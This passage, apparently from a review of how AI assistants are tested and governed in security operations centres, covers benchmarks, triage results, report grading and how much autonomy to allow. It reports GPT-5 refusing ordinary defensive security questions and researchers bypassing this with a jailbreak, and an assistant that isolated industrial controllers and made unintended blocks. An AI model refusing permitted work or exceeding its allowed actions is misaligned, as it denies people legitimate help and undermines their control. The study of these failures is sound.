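| Retrieval coverage | 0.863 | 0.817 |
| Grouping | 0.565 | 0.519 |
| Ordering | 0.764 | 0.943 |
| Grounding | 0.573 | 0.610 |
| Attribution gap | 0.306 | 0.054 |

Ordering improved greatly, and the assistant used almost all the evidence it found. Coverage and grouping got slightly worse, perhaps because revision left fewer turns for searching. The study tested one model on 12 scenarios, with one run of each, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. It also tested the memory and the checks only together, so its results can't show which helped more.

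Letting the assistant retrieve more records or take more turns helped it find more evidence but not write a better timeline. In tests of GLM-5.2 on 24 scenarios, raising the number of records per search from 32 to 64 increased coverage from 74% to 85%, but the attribution gap rose from 12% to 21% and grounding fell slightly. Raising the turn limit from 15 to 25 increased coverage to 82%, but it reduced ordering from 94% to 89% and used 40% more tokens. A SOC that pays for longer runs may therefore get more evidence in the assistant's query log but little improvement in the write-up.

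These tests also show that the attribution gap alone is not enough to judge an assistant. When each search returned only one record, the gap was zero because the assistant cited everything relevant that it saw, but its coverage was only 25%.

### A second test with newer models

*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, September 2026) included newer models such as GPT-5.6-Terra and Qwen3.8-Max in its test. Its 450 cases come from two public collections of attack logs, but 318 have only one attack step, so only 132 test a sequence of steps. The assistant gets the defender's logs with no hint about where to start, and produces a timeline and a graph of the programs, accounts, files and network addresses involved. In the ten hardest cases, it has to read 83 log files on average.

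The language model GLM-5.2 scores the result against a reference. The "loose" score is the average of its marks for how well the result captures each true step, in any order. The "strict" score is the share of true steps that the assistant gets right in a row from the start, with a deduction if it completes the sequence and then adds unsupported actions. In the mailbox case, the loose score could be as high as 0.80 because four of the five steps are present, but the strict score would be 0.20 because the run breaks after A.

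Chen and colleagues compared 11 ways of organising assistants, most of which have several assistants working together. DyLAN had the best loose score, 0.77, and a strict score of 0.62 in the same test. CyberProvenance, which the researchers built themselves, had the best strict score, 0.65. OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant working alone with GPT-5.6-Terra, had a loose score of 0.72 and a strict score of 0.50.

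This supports the finding by Liu's team that a system can recover most of an attack's steps and still fail to put together the whole sequence. Some of the drop comes from the scoring, though, because an assistant that gets the first step wrong has a strict score of zero even if the rest of its timeline is perfect. The 0.65 can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 39.6% because the two studies used different cases and scoring, so they don't show how much newer models have improved.

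CyberProvenance has one assistant that builds up a store of evidence from the logs piece by piece and a second that tries out the suspected attack techniques on isolated machines. A third compares the results with the logs and corrects the timeline. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the system's strict score was 0.63. The score fell to 0.56 without the store of evidence, 0.55 without the trial runs, and 0.60 without the corrections. These results are better evidence that memory and checking help than those from the earlier study's 12 scenarios, because the researchers removed one part at a time and used many more cases. But a trial run shows only that a technique works and what traces it leaves. The attacker may have used another technique that leaves the same traces.

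The test itself calls for caution, partly because the same team designed it and the system that did best on most of its measures. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the reference answers from the attackers' own logs, GPT-4o checked them, and human experts then reviewed them. The automatic marks agreed closely with those of two experts, with correlations of about 0.94. However, some of the published statistics can't be right. For instance, the average log length for all cases is lower than the average at every level of difficulty.

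### Missed events and misread ones

Neither of these tests shows much about which kinds of event go missing. Anand and colleagues examined this more directly, using 51 scenarios and five models from 2025. They gave the models four tasks, which were to give a verdict on an alert and to find where the attacker had set up a way to keep access, moved to another machine or taken data out. They did not score the order of events.

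Movement between machines was the hardest to find. In the scenarios taken from OpTC, a large public collection of logs, attackers moved to another machine 19 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash found seven of these moves, the most of any model, but raised 30 false alarms. GPT-5 found one and raised three false alarms. The models were better at detecting data theft, and GPT-5 found both thefts in the OpTC scenarios without a false alarm. If an assistant misses the attacker's move to a second machine, its timeline may still look complete but will show an attack on only one machine. The SOC could then isolate that machine and leave the attacker active on another.

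Current models may miss fewer of these moves. The test's design may also have made the moves harder to find, because the models read the logs in separate pieces and software simply combined the answers. No model saw two pieces together, so none could connect a clue in one with an event in another. When two Gemini models were given larger pieces, though, the results changed little overall.

Log format affected accuracy, but the better format depended on the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the original Linux logs, it found all five ways of keeping access in the researchers' own recordings, with no false alarms. With the condensed version, it found four and raised eight false alarms. Llama 4 Maverick did better with the condensed version on every task. A SOC that changes either its model or its log format would therefore need to test the two together.

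The models also mistook harmless events for attack steps. Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 of these, the models relied heavily on names. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the name of a scheduled task, "clear_logs", as the most damning evidence. In 17, the models relied on the sequence of events, such as Windows Explorer starting a script program that ran a file called "invis.vbs". The publishers of the logs had labelled all this activity harmless, but in four of the 19 cases the researchers thought it was relevant to security and hard to classify without knowing more about the organisation.

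Checking citations would not catch this error, because the event happened and the record exists. The mistake is in the model's interpretation of the event. To catch it, an analyst has to know, or find out, whether administrators at that organisation normally run a task called "clear_logs".

Most false alarms were shared by fewer models. In the condensed logs, 350 came from only one or two of the five. Anand and colleagues suggest that combining several models could reduce false alarms, but did not test this. A second model would help less with catching omissions if both tend to miss the same kind of event, as these five did with movement between machines.

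### Sequence and cause

A timeline can list every event in the right order and still be wrong about why things happened. Reliable timestamps can show that one event came after another, but to show that the first led to the second, an analyst needs evidence that connects them, such as a record of which program started which.

Chen and colleagues give an example from a Linux machine. The logs showed that a Python program had started Bash, a program that runs typed commands. Bash then separately started stty, which changes terminal settings, and chmod, which changes file permissions. Here, chmod changed the permissions of linpeas.sh, a script that looks for ways to gain administrator rights.

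AgentVerse, another system tested with GPT-5.6-Terra, connected these events incorrectly. Its graph linked Python directly to stty, then linked stty to chmod and to the script, but the log showed that Bash had started both stty and chmod. The graph therefore presented a harmless terminal setting as a step in the attack and omitted the attacker's command session from that part of the sequence. All these programs had run, so a reader who checked only that would have missed the error.

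Ordering scores do not measure errors about cause well. Liu and colleagues state that their ordering measure covers time and does not establish cause. For most of their attacks, the reference links come from the order of events or have no independent evidence of a causal connection. Chen's team describe their strict score as a test of both time and cause, but its formula counts only steps that are correct and in sequence. Their "detail" score comes closer because it includes the links between programs, files and accounts. The best system scored 0.61 on it, but the score also covers names and other attributes, so it doesn't measure causal accuracy alone.

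Small errors in timestamps make it harder to establish what caused an event. Anand and colleagues found that the official account of the OpTC attacks often gave times that differed by seconds from those in the logs. One program can start several others within a second, so they also matched process numbers, file names, network addresses and account names to find the right records. An assistant that has only the time and a short description of each event can't use those details to tell which of several nearby events belongs to the attack.

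Confusing sequence with cause can change what a SOC does next. Suppose that in the mailbox case the assistant orders the events correctly but writes that the attacker signed in "using the phished password". The records show that the employee entered her password on the fake page and that a sign-in followed, but they may not show how the attacker signed in. He could have used a stolen session token, a small piece of data that keeps a user logged in without entering the password again. Changing the password may then leave him connected, so the analyst would need to check the sign-in record for the method used and end any open sessions.

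## Testing an assistant on past cases before it is used

A SOC already knows the outcomes of its closed cases, so it can use them to test an assistant before anyone relies on it. In the basic test, the SOC gives the assistant the alerts from those cases, hides the analysts' conclusions, and compares the assistant's results with them. Researchers have run similar tests on recorded attacks. Their scores won't carry over to another organisation, but the failures they found, and some weaknesses in the tests themselves, can help a SOC design its own tests.

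### Building the test set

The harmless cases should be a random sample of recent alerts, so that each detection rule is about as common in the test as it is in daily use. Confirmed attacks are scarce, so the SOC should use all it has. Even if an assistant catches 20 attacks out of 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, because at that rate it would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty. It would have to catch about 60 out of 60 to bring that upper limit down to 5%.

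Closed cases also contain analysts' mistakes. If an analyst closed a real attack as harmless, an assistant that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. Before the test, a second analyst should therefore re-examine a sample of the cases closed as harmless. Exercises in which a hired team attacks the organisation are another good source of cases, because the team's notes record what it did.

Next, the SOC has to remove the verdict and closing notes, which would give the assistant the answer. The answer may also appear in a comment, in a later ticket that mentions the case, or in a block that someone put on an address afterwards. A new lookup on an outside service can reveal it too. If many more of VirusTotal's engines flag the November case's domain a year later, the assistant will have better evidence than the analyst had. The SOC can avoid this by replaying the results saved in the ticket.

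The wording of a task can reveal the answer. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 229 questions from 25 training exercises for junior analysts. They replaced company and user names, gave the files neutral names, and rewrote questions that assumed something the investigator was supposed to discover. For example, one question originally asked which address carried out the port scan (an attempt to find open services by trying many ports). The new version asked whether there was any evidence of a port scan and, if so, which address was responsible.

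The rewording could make a question easier or harder. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, got the original port scan question wrong because it picked an address by traffic volume. It got the new version right after checking which ports each address had tried. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, found a web address in a memory dump when the question mentioned a PHP file, and missed it when the question mentioned only "a file". Real alerts seldom include such hints, so its failure without the hint better indicates how it would perform at work.

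Before the first run, the SOC should write down the correct verdict for each case and a short list of key findings, with the records that support them. Someone who writes the list after reading the assistant's report may be tempted to accept its account. Some closed cases remain unresolved, and the SOC should record their verdict as "uncertain".

The assistant should run on every case several times. Jajodia and colleagues chose the settings that make a model's output as repeatable as possible, then ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each task. The models still used different commands between runs, and one wrong command could change the final answer. GPT-4o's scores varied more on the harder tasks.

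Anyone who adjusts the assistant's instructions should do so using different cases from those used to test it. The cases should be split by incident rather than by alert, because alerts from the same attack tend to look alike.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks. The table compares three invented assistants:

| Assistant | Attacks caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Alerts left for analysts | Accuracy |
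|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calls every alert harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| B is cautious | 9 | 50 | 59 | 94.9% |
| C is selective | 5 | 5 | 10 | 99.0% |

Assistants A and C are both 99% accurate, but A misses every attack and C misses half of them. B has the lowest accuracy, but most SOCs would choose it because it misses one attack and still spares the analysts 941 alerts. Accuracy counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, and harmless alerts are so common that they determine nearly all of the score.

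Measuring two rates separately avoids this problem. The miss rate is the share of attacks that the assistant calls harmless (10% for B), and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless alerts that it calls attacks (5% for B). Neither depends on how many attacks are in the test, so a SOC can include every attack it has and then work out what the rates would mean for its normal mix of alerts. The share of closed alerts that were harmless is less useful, because even A scores 99% on it.

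Many assistants can also mark an alert "uncertain". This verdict needs its own column, because an attack marked "uncertain" still reaches an analyst, but giving a harmless alert the same verdict saves no work.

### Five ways to triage the same alerts

The largest of the recent triage tests had results that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed a public four-day recording of a staged attack through a SIEM, which raised alerts as it would in a SOC. They took a sample of 1,247, of which 225 belonged to the attack. The assistant started from one alert, had to search for all other evidence itself, and could not see the correct labels. The model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and the researchers organised it in five ways:

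- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and then decides.
- ReAct, the loop used in the November case, makes up to five searches and chooses each one in light of the last.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine reviews its own verdict and may change it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes questions to check its verdict, answers them and then reconsiders.

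Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best, missing 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Self-Consistency missed 54.2% and Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2%. Accuracy calculated from the published scores is about 93% for Direct-Prompt and about 82% for Chain-of-Verification. An assistant that called all 1,247 alerts harmless would also be about 82% accurate.

Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 misses came after an investigation that retrieved no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the assistant searched for the wrong name or hour. Some of these alerts may have been harder, so the figures don't prove that empty results caused the misses. But a SOC reviewing its own test results can start with the alerts that the assistant closed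 after finding no records.

Asking the model to check its own verdicts made them less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, mostly by turning dismissals into false alarms. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted what it already had.

None of the five consistently did more work before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though a closed alert may get no further review. Four of the five ran fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one.

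Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, AIDA, to fix these faults. One model investigates and proposes a verdict, and a second challenges it without access to the first one's reasoning. A third makes the decision and is instructed to require stronger evidence for closing an alert. On the same alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms.

The make-up of the test set considerably weakens this result. Two detection rules, both for web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught those 220 with no false alarms, beating AIDA without reading any logs. A SOC should check its own test set for shortcuts like this by counting the attack and harmless alerts from each rule.

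Nearly all the attack alerts also came from two scans of the web server. Direct-Prompt flagged 86 of the 126 alerts from one and 47 of the 94 from the other, so an analyst would have learned of both scans. A per-alert miss rate can make an assistant look worse than it is, but it can also hide the misses that matter. Only two alerts concerned privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains administrator rights, and AIDA missed one of them. It is better to report misses per attack and per attack stage as well.

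It isn't clear what made AIDA better, either. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating model alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system (92.6%), and the two reviewing models mainly reduced false alarms, from five to one. Much of the improvement over the other five approaches probably comes from the investigating model's instructions and the way the system records evidence. The researchers had adjusted those instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, so a second recording, with a different attack and the same instructions, is better evidence. In that recording, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among the 317 harmless ones.

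The choice of model made an even bigger difference. AIDA again caught 92.6% of the attacks in the subset with Qwen3.5 9B, a small free model from Alibaba, but only 9.3% with Llama 3.1 8B, a free model of about the same size from Meta. A vendor's test result for one model is therefore a poor guide to how the same product will perform with another.

### When the evidence comes with the alert

Jajodia and colleagues got much better triage results. They gave four models 135 alerts, 55 of them attacks, and asked for a verdict on each. GPT-5 caught 52 of the 55 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught 54 and raised 7 false alarms.

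The models were newer than GPT-4.1, but they also had an easier task. Each alert came with a file of the network traffic around it, so the model only had to interpret the evidence. In a real SOC, an assistant usually has to find the evidence too.

Attacks made up 41% of the test alerts, far more than in normal work. Claude raised false alarms on 7 of the 80 harmless alerts, a rate of 8.75%. If only 10 of 1,000 alerts were attacks, that rate would produce about 87 false alarms, so most of the alerts Claude escalated would be harmless. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts, but its true rate could still be nearly 4%, which would produce about 36 false alarms in the same 1,000 alerts.

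The same study's 25 longer exercises required a full investigation, with questions such as what the attacker downloaded and how the malware hid itself. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, answering an average of 82% of the questions in each exercise correctly, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got every question right in 5. Both measures are worth reporting because the average alone suggests a fairly reliable assistant, even though about two in three of Claude's write-ups would contain at least one wrong or missing answer.

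Early failures often caused later ones. A model that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic could not answer any later question about it. Older models also tended to give up, as GPT-4o did on about a quarter of the questions. When the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed, it usually gave a wrong answer. It did so on 11% of the questions, ran out of turns on 5% and gave up on fewer than 2%.

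GPT-5 at first refused some of the work because it classed defensive security questions as violations of its rules. The researchers got past the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. A SOC is unlikely to use jailbreaks in daily work, so its own test should count refusals as failures.

Solutions to these exercises are public, so the models may have seen them in training. To check, the researchers tried seven newer network exercises, published after two of the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of the questions and GPT-4o answered 37%, compared with average scores of 69% and 51% on the network exercises in the main test. Jajodia and colleagues conclude from the unchanged ranking that memory had little influence. But both scores fell, which could mean that memory had helped on the older exercises or that the new ones were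 harder. A SOC that uses its own unpublished cases mostly avoids this problem.

### Whether the assistant investigated or restated the alert

If most of the test alerts are real attacks, an assistant can usually reach the right verdict by restating the alert. One way to detect this is to run the same model on the same alerts without letting it search, and compare how often its verdicts are correct with and without searches.

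Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, compared a full and a stripped-down version of an assistant, using four small models. They invented an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server, one recorded during an attack and one at a quiet time. In the full version, the model chose from a list of ready-made searches, could write its own, and searched the text logs for keywords. It then summarised the results and gave a verdict. In the stripped-down version, the model gave a verdict from the alert and a short overview of the network events. Each model ran 100 times on each set of logs.

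| Model | Attack logs, no searches | Attack logs, with searches | Quiet logs, with searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% uncertain | 100% attack | 100% uncertain |
| Qwen3 30B | 65% uncertain, 35% harmless | 95% attack | 85% harmless |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99% uncertain | 94% attack | 89% harmless |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% harmless | 81% attack | 52% harmless |

Without searches, no model ever recognised the attack. Most answers were "uncertain" according to the paper's figures, although its text says that all the models called the attack harmless, which would be a much more dangerous mistake. With searches, all four models recognised the attack in most runs, and only 2 of the 400 runs on the quiet logs ended in a false alarm. The searches clearly provided information that the alert did not contain.

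GPT-5-mini's perfect score on the attack is less impressive because it never called the alert harmless on the quiet logs, so an analyst would still have had to look at every alert. A single run per case is not enough, because at Gemma's 81% success rate, three runs would all be correct only about half the time.

A hundred runs on one attack measure how consistent a model is, not how many kinds of attack it can recognise. The instructions also told the model to look for repeated login failures and scanning, and the attack included both. Eilertsen and colleagues call the work a preliminary test, and a different attack could easily produce different results.

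The SOC can also check whether an assistant has investigated by marking which key findings were already in the alert and scoring only the rest. In the November case, the alert gave the outside address and the name of the malware, and the assistant had to discover the internal computer and its owner. A report that repeated only the address and the malware name would get no credit, even if its verdict was right.

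### Grading the written reports

Software can score a verdict, but grading a written report requires reading it. Analysts could do this, but 100 cases with three runs each would give them 300 reports to mark, so many researchers use a second language model as the grader. It receives the report, a question and a scale, and returns a mark. In some tests it also receives the correct answer. Jajodia and colleagues, for instance, had a Gemini model compare each answer with the reference answer.

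A grader without a reference can judge only the report itself. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* tested how well such grades agree with those of practitioners. The researchers drew up a checklist from 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Its items include whether the report gives a source for its evidence and whether anyone looked at related alerts from the same period. Five practitioners then graded 50 reports, 40 from real SOCs and ten written by a language model. About three practitioners graded each report, scoring 10 to 15 checklist items on a five-point scale.

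The grades depended heavily on the prompt. The grading model was too generous with a simple prompt and too harsh with detailed instructions for each item, when it marked reports down for minor faults. The researchers' method combines the two approaches. With several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, its grades had a correlation of about 0.6 with the practitioners' grades.

The study describes the correlation of 0.6 between the model's marks and the practitioners' marks as acceptable. That may be good enough to compare two versions of an assistant over many reports, but it is too weak to pass or fail a single report. If 0.6 is the ordinary linear correlation, the model's marks account for only 36% of the variation in the practitioners' marks. All 40 real reports had concluded that the alert was harmless, so the study provides little evidence of how the method would grade a report on a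 serious attack.

A bigger limitation is that the grader had no access to the logs. One report in the study blamed unusual traffic on maintenance work. The simple prompt gave this explanation full marks, while the combined method produced the reasonable objection that the report did not connect any particular maintenance job to the traffic. Neither version could check whether maintenance had caused the traffic. Agreement was much closer, at about 0.94, in the timeline test by Chen and colleagues, where the grader had a reference to compare with. The two tests differ in other ways too, but a reference at least gives the grader a way to recognise false statements.

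A SOC should therefore give each report two scores. The first is for form, which means whether the report states a verdict, gives reasons, cites evidence and recommends a next step. The second is for accuracy, which means how many key findings the report gets right and how many of its claims no record supports. A report on the November case that had every section but named the wrong computer would get full marks for form and fail on accuracy. Averaging the two scores could hide that failure, so the SOC should report them separately.

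The SOC needs to test the grader too. Analysts can mark a sample of the reports without seeing the grader's marks, and the SOC can compare the two sets. The SOC can also change a machine name or a time in a few correct reports and check whether the grader marks the changes as errors.

### What past cases leave out

A test on closed cases covers only the kinds of attack the SOC has already recognised. An assistant may do well on these cases because they resemble thousands of published examples, but do badly on a new technique that leaves different traces. The test also omits attacks that never raised an alert.

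Closed cases also tend to have complete evidence, because someone managed to close them. Jajodia and colleagues assume in their study that all the files an investigator needs are intact and available. In practice, a log source may stop sending data, or an attacker may delete the records. A SOC can test part of this by rerunning some cases with one log source switched off, though this covers only the sources it thinks to switch off. The assistant should report that the source is missing and not treat the lack of records as a sign that nothing happened. AIDA helps here because it records a failed search differently from one that finds nothing.

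Local exceptions are harder to test. A login at 3 a.m. may be an intruder or an administrator doing approved maintenance, and the answer may be in a calendar or a colleague's memory. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts stay ambiguous without such information, and suggest giving the assistant access to account roles and records of approved changes. Exceptions also change, so a test run in March can't cover a contractor who starts in June.

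The assistant also changes. Vendors had withdrawn two of the 11 models in Jajodia and colleagues' study by the time it was published. A SOC should keep its test set and rerun it whenever the model, the instructions or the connected tools change.

None of these tests included the analysts who would read the results. An assistant with a 10% miss rate may be safe if analysts recheck the alerts it closes, but dangerous if they stop rechecking because its record is good. Tsegai and colleagues leave for future work how analysts would use AIDA's record of an investigation and how often they would overrule it. A SOC has to test that separately, with its own analysts reading the reports.

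## Deciding what the assistant may do without approval

Testing gives a SOC an estimate of how often its assistant is wrong, but the harm from a mistake depends on what the SOC lets the assistant do. If the assistant can only run searches, misreading a log wastes some of an analyst's time. If it can also shut down servers, the same mistake may stop a company from taking orders. The SOC therefore has to decide whether each action needs approval, rather than choose one setting for the whole assistant.

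### Three questions about each action

For each action, the SOC can ask whether it could be undone, how many people it would affect, and how much harm waiting for an analyst could cause. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the software company Dariel, proposes a similar rule in IT-Online. He would let an assistant take limited, easily reversed actions with little or no approval. It would have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, reach more systems or change who has access to what.

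In an invented example, an assistant reports that an ordinary laptop is infected, and an analyst would need half an hour to check. If the report is right, the delay adds an average of 200 hours of cleanup. If it is wrong, isolating the laptop at once loses its owner 4 hours. If the probability of infection is p, the average loss is 200 × p hours from waiting and 4 × (1 − p) hours from acting at once. The two are equal when p is 4 ÷ 204, or about 2%, so above that figure acting at once loses less time on average.

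Now suppose the machine is a server, and isolating it needlessly makes 500 people each lose an hour, for a total of 500 hours. The break-even probability rises to 500 ÷ 700, or about 71%. All these hour figures are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to close the gap between 2% and 71%.

No SOC should isolate laptops at a 2% probability of compromise, because 49 of every 50 isolated machines would be healthy and staff would soon demand that the isolations stop. The probability also has to come from the assistant's record on past cases, because a model can write "95% confident" in a report without being right 95% of the time.

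These settings would be defensible for an ordinary office:

| Action | Can the SOC undo it? | Who feels a mistake? | What does delay cost? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | There is nothing to undo | Nobody directly | Every later step waits | Runs alone, with read-only access |
| Close an alert | Yes, but only if someone notices the mistake | Nobody at first, then possibly the whole organisation | Little, apart from a longer queue | Needs approval, except for alert types on which the assistant has passed a test |
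| Isolate an ordinary laptop | Yes, within minutes | One person | A lot if the attacker is moving to other machines | Runs alone on strong evidence, with prompt review by an analyst |
| Disable an account | Yes, but work stops in the meantime | One person, or many if software uses the account | A lot if the attacker is signed in | Runs alone on strong evidence for ordinary staff; needs approval for administrators and for accounts that software uses |
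| Change a server | Sometimes not | Everyone who depends on it | Depends on the attack | Needs approval from someone who knows the server |

Locking accounts is the most contentious action in the table. In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, one analyst argued that acting late is a bigger risk than locking the wrong account, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another thought automated actions were too risky altogether. The first analyst's argument is probably right for an office worker's account at midnight, but it is wrong for the account of a doctor on a night shift or one that the payroll software needs to run.

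Some steps are milder than disabling an account. Aaron Bugal, a regional security chief at the security company Sophos, told PCQuest that a SOC can stop a user from opening new sessions while the investigation continues. This doesn't interrupt the user's existing work, but it may also leave an attacker's existing session open, so it would not be enough in the mailbox case, where the attacker could have stolen a session token.

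A SOC manager in the interviews described a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft and the model had no information about the company's normal routines. An assistant that made this mistake and had permission to isolate servers could have stopped the backups, and the company might have found out only when it needed one.

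### Why closing an alert counts as an action

Slankamenac lists closing alerts among the jobs an assistant can usefully take over, as long as the false alarm is obvious and the assistant records its reason. But closing an alert ends the investigation, and a wrong closure is much harder to discover than a wrongly isolated laptop, whose owner calls the help desk within minutes. If an assistant closes an alert about a real attack, the case disappears from the analysts' list of remaining work and nobody calls to report the mistake.

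An analyst could reopen a wrongly closed case with one click, but she has no reason to look for it. Assistant B in the earlier example closed 941 of 1,000 alerts, and one of the 941 was a real attack. A written reason for closing an alert helps only if somebody reads it, and reading all 941 would take much of the time the assistant saved. Meanwhile, the attacker keeps working, and the SOC may delete the relevant logs on its usual schedule.

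A SOC can still allow some automatic closures. It could limit them to alert types for which it has tested the assistant on enough real attacks, and keep the query results with each closed case. It could also bar the assistant from closing any alert for which its searches failed or found nothing, since Tsegai and colleagues found that one assistant dismissed nearly every attack in that situation. Analysts should recheck a random sample of the closures. People should continue to handle alert types that are so rare that the SOC will never have enough attacks to test the assistant on.

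The strongest objection to requiring human review is that many SOCs get more alerts than their analysts can read. If nobody would otherwise look at an alert, an assistant's investigation is an improvement. Even then, the case file should state that no person reviewed the alert, so that the next analyst doesn't rely on the closure.

### Levels of autonomy

Researchers often describe these choices as a scale. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, adapted theirs from the car industry's levels of driving automation:

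| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All the work | Analysts read raw logs and block addresses by hand |
| 1 | Ranks alerts and recommends steps | Make every decision | An analyst accepts a recommendation to reset a password |
| 2 | Handles routine detection and prepares responses | Approve critical steps | The system is ready to isolate an infected server and waits for an analyst |
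| 3 | Carries out defined tasks alone | Supervise and handle exceptions | The system deletes phishing emails and isolates infected computers |
| 4 | Runs almost everything, including recovery | Set policy and audit decisions | The system contains a ransomware attack and writes the report |

The levels give a SOC and its suppliers common terms, but they are more useful for describing single actions than whole products. Under the settings above, the same assistant would be at Level 4 for reading logs, Level 3 for isolating a laptop and Level 2 at most for changing a server. A supplier's claim of "Level 3" is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the supplier says which actions it covers.

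Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy (A) a task should have:

A = 1 − (w₁C + w₂R) × (1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the system, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much complexity and risk count. For example, if both weights are 0.5 and the task is to change an important server, with a complexity of 0.8 and a risk of 0.9, then a trust of 0.5 gives an autonomy of about 0.58, which is Level 2. If the server is just as important but trust rises to 0.9, autonomy rises to about 0.92, which is Level 4.

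The formula gives an assistant full autonomy at full trust, whatever the risk, which is a poor rule for a SOC. Analysts could come to trust an assistant because it handles phishing emails well, and the formula would then let it rebuild servers without approval. The formula also leaves out the harm caused by delay, and the paper doesn't explain how a SOC would measure risk or trust. The formula is more useful as a sketch of how the researchers think these factors relate than as a way to calculate how much autonomy to allow.

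The framework also recommends low autonomy (0.1 to 0.3) for investigating an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, because the task is hard and uncertain. That limit seems right for drawing conclusions but too strict for gathering evidence. An assistant that can only read logs does no harm by looking into such an attack on its own, as long as a person judges what it finds.

### What the CyberAlly case supports

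Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with CyberAlly, an assistant that several of them had helped build from OpenAI's GPT models. It worked in a simulated SOC for a sea port, with 55 virtual machines. In a series of exercises, teams of four attackers and ten defenders fought over the port's depth sensors, a conveyor belt for iron ore and a driverless train. CyberAlly sorted alerts, looked up related records and proposed responses in the defenders' chat channel. It was nominally at Level 2, where major actions need approval.

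In the reported results, the share of false alarms fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. The share of tickets that the system created automatically rose from 10% to 75%.

The case is reasonable evidence that analysts and an assistant can work together in this way, but weak evidence for the size of the gains, because the paper describes no comparison team that defended the same port without CyberAlly. The researchers also trained the assistant on data from five of these exercises, and they don't make clear whether those included the two for which they report detailed times. If so, the assistant had an advantage it wouldn't have against a new attacker.

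CyberAlly's handling of alerts it classified as harmless is a bigger concern. It archived them and sent only suspicious alerts to the analysts for joint review. Archiving more alerts would reduce false alarms even if some of those archived were real attacks. The exercises were an unusually good chance to check for missed attacks, because the attackers could have said exactly what they had done. But the paper reports only that wrong classifications were "rare" and gives no count of attacks among the archived alerts.

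The case also doesn't show that higher levels are safe. As the exercises went on, the defenders let CyberAlly isolate computers and block addresses by itself under supervision, and they had to reverse some unintended blocks. In the train scenario, it isolated industrial controllers, the small computers that operate machinery, before it suggested a wider inspection. Cutting off a controller on a real railway could affect a moving train, so this action belongs with server changes in the table or in a stricter category of its own.

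Mohsin and colleagues report that analysts checked everything at first and later stepped in only when necessary, which they interpret as trust that the assistant had earned. They may be right, but analysts who had become tired of checking would have behaved the same way. Only a count of the errors the analysts caught and missed could distinguish the two explanations.

### What practitioners would hand over

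People who work in SOCs are wary of this change in behaviour. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners who had used language models: seven analysts, nine security engineers, three specialists who test their own organisations by attacking them, and six managers or security chiefs. In sessions averaging 79 minutes, each participant listed possible uses, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it. Near the end, participants rated five risks that the researchers presented: fabricated or inaccurate content, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance.

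Participants in almost all the interviews gave over-reliance the highest rating, above fabricated content. They feared it mainly because an analyst who accepts a wrong verdict may let a real attack through. They blamed time pressure, tiredness, lack of expertise and growing familiarity with the tool. Some also thought analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

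Only a minority would trust a language model to make decisions on its own, and most wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. Erring this way would make automatic closures safer, but it would also send analysts more harmless alerts to approve, and people stop checking after a long run of those.

The study records opinions, so it can't show how often over-reliance causes a missed attack. The researchers chose the five risks and left out attacks on the model itself, which participants kept raising unprompted. Most participants were in Western Europe, and ten came from the researchers' own industry contacts. The paper also uses words such as "minority" instead of counts, so that finding can't be converted into a percentage.

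### What analysts asked a chatbot

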